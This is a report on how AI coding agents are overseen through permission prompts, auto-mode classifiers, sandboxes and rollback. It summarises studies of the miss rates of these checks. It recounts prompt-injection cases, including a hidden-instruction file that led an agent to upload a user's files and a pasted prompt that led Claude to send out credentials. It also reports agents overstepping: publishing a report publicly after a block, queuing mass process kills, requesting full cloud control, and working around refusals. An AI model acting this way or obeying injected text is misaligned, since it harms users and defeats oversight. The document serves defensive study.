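# Sandboxes, rollback and pull-request review in place of per-action approval of AI agents

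## What an agent does, and where a person can still correct it

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task, choosing and running one action after another. People use agents to write code, change databases, send messages and spend money. Agent products used to ask a person to approve each risky action, which is called per-action approval. Many now ask less often and rely more on limits on what the agent can reach, automatic checks, logs, saved states, and a person's review of the finished work. People therefore tend to review actions later, sometimes after they have run, so this approach depends on how likely it is that mistakes can still be corrected at that stage.

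### From text to action

A language model on its own produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a program that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls an "agentic harness". The harness gives the model tools, such as reading a file, running a command or calling a web service. The model replies with a request to use one of them (a tool call), and the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. Then the model picks the next call.

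Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a user asking the agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Only the edit is meant to change anything. A longer task can involve dozens of such steps, and the user can stop the agent or type a correction at any time.

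Because the model only ever makes requests, the harness and the operating system can refuse them, whatever the model has concluded.

### Prompts, sandboxes, logs and saved copies

A permission prompt requires a person to allow or refuse one action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that reviews actions in the background and blocks risky ones. From version 2.1.283 on, Auto is the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. One argument for fewer prompts is that people overwhelmed by them often grant too much, as Michael and Roesner (2026) point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and mostly found one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automatic reviewers that gave users little insight or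 control.

A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and programs an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the security guide for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval. By default, when Codex runs on a user's own computer, the operating system lets it write only inside the current workspace and blocks network access. A user who turns on network access can restrict it to an allowlist of permitted destinations. Even inside the workspace, the folder where the version-control program Git stores the project's history stays read-only, which helps protect the copies a user would restore from. OpenAI also offers a reviewer agent that can answer approval requests in the user's place, but it reviews only actions that already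 need approval, so actions that stay inside the sandbox run without that extra review.

An audit log records what happened, which can help a person work out what needs repair, but it doesn't repair anything itself. If users switch the export on, Codex can export their prompts, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls and the network requests that it allowed or denied. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses these records after a security alert. The alert shows that something odd happened on a machine, and the log helps to explain what the user wanted and what the agent was trying to do.

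A checkpoint is a saved copy of part of the agent's state or workspace, and a rollback restores it. The recovery boundary is the set of things that the checkpoint saves and the rollback restores. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, and the user can return to the earlier version by pressing Escape twice. Its recovery boundary includes only file changes, and a restore skips certain linked files. Anthropic states that checkpoints cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases, web services and deployments.

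Finished code usually reaches a person as a diff, a line-by-line record of changes to a set of files. A pull request is a proposed change, shown as a diff, that others can review before someone merges it into the code base. OpenAI advises users to give Codex a separate branch, commit often so they can roll back in small steps, and treat its suggestions like any other pull request.

### Four points of correction

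These devices give people four chances to correct an agent.

- Before an action, a person or an automatic reviewer can refuse it. The price is a delay, plus the attention of whoever has to answer.
- Limits on what is reachable rule out whole kinds of action in advance. An administrator sets them once, and nobody has to be watching when they take effect. They also block some legitimate work.
- Before a result is accepted, a reviewer can reject the pull request or send it back. That wastes some of the agent's work and takes up the reviewer's time.
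- After an action has taken effect, someone has to restore the earlier state, offset the damage or live with it.

Reviewing an agent's result comes too late to prevent what the agent has already done to outside systems. A reviewer can reject a patch but can't unsend an email that the agent sent while writing it. Stopping the agent doesn't undo such actions either. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a prototype for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. When the user pauses the agent and revises the task, TaskVM discards any action that the agent was still preparing under the old instructions. The paper does not claim that TaskVM can reverse actions already sent.

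EU law requires that people be able to correct high-risk AI systems at several of these points. The current text of Article 14 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and can use a stop button or something similar to halt the system in a safe state. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved it, according to the National Law Review. An agent that repairs billing software would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Article 14 also does not explain how to reverse an output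 when the output is an action.

### Which actions can be undone

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, offer a way to think about this. They consider a user who changes her mind while an agent is at work, and ask what determines the cost of the change. At any time *t*, they describe the agent's state as a pair. The epistemic state *E* is the agent's context, beliefs and gathered information. The world state *W* is whatever the agent has changed outside itself. *E* is always restorable, because the harness can cut the context back to an earlier point, whereas *W* is restorable only in part. (The "always" needs a small qualification for real products. Claude Code also saves notes to a memory file that later sessions load, and cutting back the conversation does not by itself alter that file.)

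They then sort actions by their effect on *W*:

- Idempotent actions leave *W* unchanged, so there is nothing to undo. Reading a file or querying a database belongs here.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. For an action *a* there is another, *a*⁻¹, such that running *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Creating a file and then deleting it is the standard case.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can bring the world into an acceptable state. The agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a booking and pay the fee.
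- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or none at a tolerable cost. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The scheme follows older database theory, in particular the saga, a long job split into steps that each have a compensating action. The label "idempotent" is a little misleading. Formally, an action is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once, but such an action can still change the world. For example, setting a price to zero is idempotent, but it can change the price. The verbal definition, no change to *W*, is safer to use.

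If an action conflicts with the user's revised request, correcting it involves no loss if the action is idempotent, usually little if it is reversible, and always some if it is compensable. After an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully meet the new request, and a more capable model would not change that. Different tools or a different order of work can help, for example a cancellation function where none existed, or a plan that leaves irreversible steps until last. These claims are nearly true by definition, as the paper's short proof shows, so the scheme is useful only if real actions fit the classes.

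The experiments give some support, in artificial conditions. Zhai and colleagues had agents plan events, arrange travel or prepare reports with simulated tools, each labelled in advance with its class. The user's request changed right after the first action that the agent could not exactly undo. In the main set of 1,008 runs, going back only as far as the earliest conflicting action scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, as judged by another language model, and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17, a difference within statistical noise, and discarded 11.41 steps. The partial rollback therefore kept most of the work that a restart discarded, but both methods scored below an agent that knew the revised request from the start, which scored 3.79.

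Another proposal is to measure a task by the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. This seems too crude for judging risk because it counts the tools but not how often the agent uses them. For example, an agent with one payment tool among twenty can still call it a hundred times.

Yang and colleagues use nearly the same classes and warn against an "illusion of complete reversibility", so TaskVM's rollback screen marks the effects it cannot offset. In a small set of automated tests, TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for it, while two ordinary agents with no restore function did so in none of 8. In a separate study, 37 people each used both TaskVM and a chat interface to follow replayed runs with the same outcomes, and they reported more trust and a stronger sense of control over recovery with TaskVM. This is encouraging for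 the design, but it also means that an interface can raise people's confidence without making anything in the run they are watching more recoverable.

Rollback also cannot undo what other people have seen. Zhai and colleagues put the agent's beliefs in a separate category but treat everyone else's as part of the world state, where no rollback reaches them. Suppose an agent writes a wrong balance into a customer's account and staff restore the correct figure an hour later. The database is back as it was, but a customer who looked at her account during that hour has seen the wrong balance and may have paid it, and another company's software may have copied it. An externally visible action, one that people or systems outside the operator's control can see or use, may be reversible in the operator's records but at best compensable for those it reached. The action's class can also get worse with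 time, since every extra hour gives more people a chance to see the error.

### An example: the billing bug

Suppose a company's software has charged some customers twice. An employee tells an agent to fix the bug and put things right with the customers. The agent works in a disposable sandbox that holds no passwords or customer data, and the company has saved a copy of the test database.

| Step | Class | Why |
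|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Reversible | A checkpoint or Git can bring back the exact earlier text. |
| Runs the tests | Idempotent | The tests only check the code, provided that they call no live service. |
| Installs a package | Reversible | The company can throw the sandbox away. Uninstalling alone might not be enough, because a package can run its own scripts during installation. |
| Alters the test database | Reversible | The saved copy restores it. Without a copy, the loss of unique data would be irreversible. |
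| Opens a pull request | Compensable | The agent can close it, but colleagues may already have read it or started work on it. |
| Sees the change released | Compensable | The company can put the old version back, but any wrong invoices sent in the meantime need separate correction. |
| Issues refunds | Irreversible | Once a payment has settled, the company cannot take it back on its own and depends on the recipient to return it. |
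| Emails customers | Compensable | A second email can correct the first, but nobody can make the recipients unread it. |

The refund is the least obvious entry because it is itself a compensation for the double charge. But it is also a payment, and if the agent sends it twice or to the wrong customer, the company has a new error to correct.

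## Permission prompts in Claude Code: did people catch dangerous commands?

The idea that people stop reading frequent prompts is older than AI agents. Psychologists call this habituation, meaning that people respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it. Researchers have measured habituation to computer security warnings with brain scanners and eye trackers, and on people's own phones.

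Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people warnings repeatedly while recording their brain activity with functional MRI. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling, but it fell less when the warning looked different each time. This is only indirect evidence about decisions, since someone who recognises a warning at a glance might still respond to it correctly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, also looked at behaviour. People's attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week, with partial recovery between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps heeded privacy warnings less and less, though the decline was slower for warnings that changed appearance.

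Some warnings do work. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users clicked past about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, while Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about faulty encryption certificates. A coding agent's prompts look much alike and can appear dozens of times in a session, so users seem likely to pay less attention to them over time.

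### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled test of permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

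The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. By subtraction, 137 were stopped by both and 110 got past both.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with habituation, but habituation explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose when to make the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

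Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, which is one reason for caution. A bigger problem is that the testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own code, passwords or customers at risk. They had little reason to study each command and might have approved some they would refuse at work. The published result also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all of them, so a full comparison would need to show how often the testers and the classifier refused harmless commands in the same sessions.

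Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, so the difference might not come from the reviewer.

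### What a 97% approval rate can show

The same announcement gives a 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, and an earlier post from the company gave 93%. People often cite such figures as evidence that users approve without reading, but the figures prove little alone. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses, and *m* the share of dangerous ones that the user approves. Then

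approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pm*

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, with *f* and *m* both zero, approves 99.9% of prompts, while someone who approves everything approves 100%. With so few dangerous prompts, the approval rate depends almost entirely on *f*, which measures how often people turn down harmless requests. A user with a 97% approval rate refuses 30 prompts in 1,000, at least 29 of them harmless. We can't tell from that rate whether the user caught the dangerous one.

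Anthropic contrasts the 3% refusal rate with the 39% of the agent's proposed plans that users reject. This shows that people don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. But plans arrive less often than command prompts, set out the whole approach, and can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous. A user who rejects one may just want a different design. The contrast is consistent with habituation to command prompts, but it would probably appear even if users read both with the same care.

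Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice means almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so without automatic review those sessions would have no review.

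### A study in which people refused more

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised the same scripted day, in which an assistant handled email and a calendar, organised a trip to the airport and dealt with the follow-up in the evening. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked (overreach), for example by adding $12 of travel insurance, reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

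Thirty-four participants had to allow or refuse every action. They approved 96 of their 238 prompts for overreaching actions (40.3%) and stopped about 60%, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%. The participants still let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead, so they weren't simply refusing a lot.

Neither group had anything real to lose, so low stakes can't explain the gap by themselves. Several other differences could:

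- Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. The testers judged a command, and its text doesn't necessarily reveal its effects.
- Seven of the 18 requests were overreach, compared with one planted command in a tester's whole session. Someone who keeps meeting objectionable requests has a reason to keep looking for them.
- Supervising the assistant was the participants' whole job for about 11 minutes. The testers had a coding task to finish, and the prompts interrupted it.
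- Just before the task, the participants had answered eight questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take, which may have put them on the alert.
- The two studies counted different things. Refusing travel insurance can be a matter of taste, whereas the testers' command was clearly dangerous.

In Yan's study, approval rates depended on the kind of request. Participants who had to approve or reject each action let through 88% of the calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of the public posts announcing that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, which many people would find helpful, the overall approval rate falls to 32%. The plain wording and the frequency of bad requests look like the most important differences from the Anthropic study, but nobody has varied them separately.

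Yan also compared approval of every action with two alternatives. In one, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. In the other, participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions | Overreach that ran |
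|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40.3% |
| Review by a model first | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup | 60.4% |

Standing rules did worst, mainly because participants seldom used them to allow or block actions outright. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that reached them as prompts. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31. Even for private information, only 10 of 35 participants chose "never". That choice would have stopped two overreach actions and no useful ones, though participants could not have known this when setting the rule.

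The difference between standing rules and approval of every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between standing rules and model review did not. The time saving was also too uncertain to count as a finding. It's not clear why people with standing rules approved more at the prompts. They saw only the actions their own rules sent to them, so their approvals are not directly comparable with those of the other groups. Setting up a policy may also have made some feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the least protective one.

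### How programmers decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own behavior, so people may well read requests less carefully than this.

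About three-quarters of respondents check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others, and 63.6% look harder at requests they didn't expect. Nearly all are more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% are more willing to grant a request when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment. Of the respondents, 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights. Checking selectively seems a sensible way to use limited attention, but it relies on people noticing which requests are unusual. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests began to look similar, which closely fits the usual description of habituation.

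About 69% also interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. One interviewee who worried about deletions relied on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. This would help people save their attention for actions they can't correct later.

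They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A person may click "allow" 20 times because they are tired or in a hurry, and software that learns from those clicks could turn them into a permanent rule. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals or got around them.

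### How auto mode decides

Auto mode takes most of these decisions away from the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without a check. So do actions that match a user's narrow "always allow" rules. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, on the reasoning that people can review them later through version control.
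- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

With the billing bug, the agent's edits to the invoice code would never reach the classifier, but an attempt to push the fix straight to the main branch would, and the default rules would block it. More than 20 of these rules cover actions such as mass deletion, turning off logging, sending internal data outside and deploying to production.

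The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. At both stages it reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they might contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

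When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run, the process stops because there is nobody to ask. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

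Auto mode was opt-in until 14 August 2026, when it became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another mode. Large organisations and API customers still had to turn it on. A later release extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file cannot turn auto mode on, so a downloaded repository cannot enable it for the user. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, so the change now reaches people who don't write code.

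### How much auto mode misses

Before the wider release, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. It blocked 0.4% of the employees' calls and missed 17% of the 52 cases. The 17% is a rough estimate because the sample is small, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

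The second stage accounts for many of the misses. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, which would have made long tasks tedious. The slower stage removed nearly all of those false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred from something the user had said that the action was authorised. A request to "clean up the PR" (pull request), for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Consent is also a weak point of permission prompts, because people click "allow" from habit.

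In August Anthropic also published results from two outside firms. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes it more convincing.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so most of the resistance must have come from the models, and the test is limited evidence about auto mode itself. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted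 a disaster in coding-agent security that year, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. An agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs running on hundreds of chips. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The first two would have been hard or impossible to reverse, so blocking them in advance was very useful. But the company selected these successes, so we can't tell from them how many similar actions got through.

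Independent researchers have found far more misses. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the highest figure. It tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine work on servers and software deployments. Each request had a clear purpose but left open which resources it covered, how far the effects might spread or how risky the work was. Across the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorised.

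The classifier did not check 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits inside the project folder. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say their test does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, since they deliberately made every request ambiguous. The test also predates the August changes. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but it suggests that a vague request gives the classifier very little information to judge by. The unchecked edits also show a gap in the reasoning behind the second tier, since another system may act on an edited file before anyone reviews it.

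A test from September used newer models. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five permission systems on unnecessary tool calls in 97 simulated tasks covering banking, travel, messaging and office work. They weighted each call by harm, so that an irreversible action affecting money or another person counted 27 times as much as a harmless extra read. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, compared with 8% to 13% for the other four systems in their standard form. It lowered the share of tasks completed only slightly, from 92.4% to 89.0%, while one of the stricter systems lowered it by at least 35 percentage points.

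That comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which Anthropic designed to stop dangerous actions, not merely unnecessary ones. Sharma and colleagues also had to instruct the agent to propose each call, and could score only the calls it agreed to make. Still, auto mode allowed 74 of the 581 attacks they could test. When they put the instruction in the user message instead of the system message, auto mode allowed every call. This might be expected, because its classifier checks the user's messages for permission.

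Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves rather than rely on auto mode. The tester study gives some reason to doubt that they will do this well, at least when a dangerous request looks like the 50 before it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewing a command after it runs instead of before. Its system, Caper, saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and gives a reviewing model a short report of what the command did. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why. On tasks that hid the harm inside a script or program that the command started, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Auto mode was one of the six, though its classifier ran on an OpenAI model in this test. Caper blocked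 1.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks. The method works only if a command's effects stay inside the workspace, so Caper cuts off outside network access while the command runs.

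## Sandboxes in Anthropic's products: what they stopped and what got out

Auto mode's classifier has to predict what a command will do from its text. A sandbox lets the command start without any such prediction, and the operating system blocks access to any file or connection outside the boundary, even if the command does something unexpected. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the three kinds of sandbox the company uses in its products and several ways they have failed.

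### How a sandbox confines a command

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Suppose a user has turned it on and the agent wants to run the tests for the billing software.

1. Claude Code starts the tests through an isolation tool, Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, and gives it a list of what the process may touch.
2. When the process tries to write a file, the operating system checks the location. It allows writes in the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. Some files in the working folder stay protected, including Claude Code's own settings, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access later.
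3. Reading is much freer. A sandboxed command can read nearly the whole computer unless the user blocks particular locations. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that this includes the files where developers commonly keep cloud passwords and login keys.
4. The process has no direct route to the network. Its traffic has to go through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the name of the requested host with an allowlist, which starts empty. In Manual mode the user decides about each new host, and in auto mode the classifier reviews the hosts along with the command.

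One command often starts many others. A test command might call a package manager, which downloads a package that runs its own installation script. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every process in this chain. Otherwise an agent, or an attacker who had misled it, could escape the limits by putting a forbidden action in a script and running it.

A sandbox needs both file limits and network limits, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. If the network is open, a compromised agent can read the keys that log the user in to other machines and send them to an attacker, even if it can't write any files. If the network is restricted but the agent can write anywhere, it can add a line to the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. That line later runs outside the sandbox, with full network access.

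The proxy normally relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program can sometimes name a permitted host and reach a different one behind it.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow the permission rules instead, and connected tool servers run with the user's full access. A setting that hides a password file from sandboxed commands therefore doesn't hide it from the agent's file-reading tool. Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient by itself for unattended work and recommends a boundary around the whole program, such as a container or virtual machine.

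### What the 84% measures

Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harm, such as how many damaging commands the sandbox stopped. The drop in prompts doesn't by itself show that the sandbox made anyone safer, since turning off every prompt would reduce them by 100%.

Fewer prompts could still improve users' decisions on those that remain. An 84% cut would turn 50 prompts into eight, so a user might stay about as attentive as Anthropic's hired testers were early in their sessions. The gain would be modest, because even then the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The remaining prompts should also be more informative, because many concern commands that would reach outside the sandbox.

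### Three designs and the damage each still allows

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each product, partly according to how well the typical user can supervise the agent.

In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, software that separates a program from the server's operating system. The files last for one session and the code can't reach the user's computer, so the agent can ruin little beyond that session's work. An escape would threaten Anthropic's infrastructure and other customers, and the company concentrated its security work on that risk before launch. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't work on the user's local files.

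Claude Code has to work on a developer's real files. At launch, it could read files freely but needed approval for every write, shell command and network request, and users were tiring of the prompts within weeks. In the sandbox, which came later, the agent can still delete or corrupt anything in the workspace that isn't specifically protected, including work the developer hasn't committed to Git, and it can read far more than it can change. A program outside the sandbox decides whether the limits apply to each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive hostile instruction or a tired user's approval can get a command past them.

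Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge shell commands. Code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. On the user's real computer, the code can access only a folder that the user selects and a Claude settings folder. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine. The agent can still damage everything in the selected folder, and the virtual machine doesn't protect services that the user connects. One setting lets the agent write files but not delete them, which protects them only partially if the agent can overwrite a document with nonsense.

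At first the entire agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, and no component was authorized to grant exceptions. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside it. The code that the program runs stayed inside, and the company says the change had little effect on security. Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers outside, where they run like any other software on the computer and administrators decide which to allow. This second change probably matters more, because the virtual machine no longer limits what those servers do.

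Cowork has the stricter boundary of the two products that work on a user's own files, but mistakes inside it could be harder to correct because a folder of contracts and spreadsheets may have no earlier versions, whereas a developer's project usually has a Git history.

There is little evidence of what the sandboxes stopped. Anthropic says that the standard components, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, have held up across its products, and that the failures were in parts it built itself. This is plausible, since attackers have been testing the standard components for years, but the company doesn't say how many escape attempts those components withstood.

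### What got out

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before any boundary was in place and before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and a settings file in the project started the attacker's command before the question "Do you trust this folder?" appeared. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it doesn't read such settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

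In a more instructive failure, an outside researcher showed that a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account through Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork must reach to work. The file limits, the network limits and the virtual machine all worked as designed. Anthropic has since added a proxy that rejects requests to that address unless they carry the session's own token.

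The February 2026 case was an internal exercise. A researcher posing as a colleague emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps, along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times. This result measures how Claude responded to one prompt, not how often employees fall for such emails.

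Claude models are fairly resistant to prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences. In the February exercise, however, the harmful instruction came from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey, and it looked like routine work.

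Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work in such a case. That seems right, but by default Claude Code's sandbox would have let a command read the credentials, leaving only the network limit to stop them from being sent out. In Manual mode, Claude Code would have asked the same employee who had just been fooled whether to allow the unfamiliar address.

These leaks differ in how much a company can correct afterwards. Revoking stolen credentials stops further use of them but doesn't undo what the thief has already done. A company can't recall a file's contents once someone else has them.

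Isolation also made problems harder to detect. Many companies install software on employees' computers that watches for signs of an attack. With Cowork, this software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened inside it. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring. By the time someone reads them, it may be too late to stop a leak.

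### An allowlist entry permits everything at that address

After the Cowork case, Anthropic stopped thinking of its allowlist as a filter on destinations and came to see each entry as a "capability grant", which lets the agent use every function reachable at that address. A developer might allow github.com so that an agent can download code, but with suitable credentials the agent could also publish code and post comments there. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* similarly warns that access to an allowed service can permit writes and deployments as well as reads.

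Narrowing a permission requires checking more than the address a request is sent to. Anthropic's fix for Cowork checks whose token a request carries, but it covers only one service, which Anthropic runs itself. To do the same for every outside service, a company would need a proxy that can decrypt traffic and tell a download from an upload.

An optional Claude Code setting gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real password, and the proxy substitutes the real one only in requests to hosts that the user has chosen. A command then can't steal the password, but it can still do anything the password allows at those hosts, so hiding the payment service's password would not prevent the billing agent from issuing a wrong refund.

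### Defaults in other coding tools

Many coding tools now include a sandbox, but they differ in whether it is on by default and how much it blocks. In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of one for its Copilot agent, which users have to turn on. The code editor Zed turns its sandbox on by default. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a mode called Auto-review, which runs shell commands in a sandbox where possible and sends other calls to a classifier. The table gives the defaults in documentation from the second half of 2026, except for Codex, whose documentation dates from June.

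| Tool | Sandbox | Network access inside it | When a command needs more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | None until the user or classifier allows a host | The agent can retry the command outside the sandbox, usually after approval |
| Codex | On | None | The agent asks the user, or a reviewer agent if the user has chosen one |
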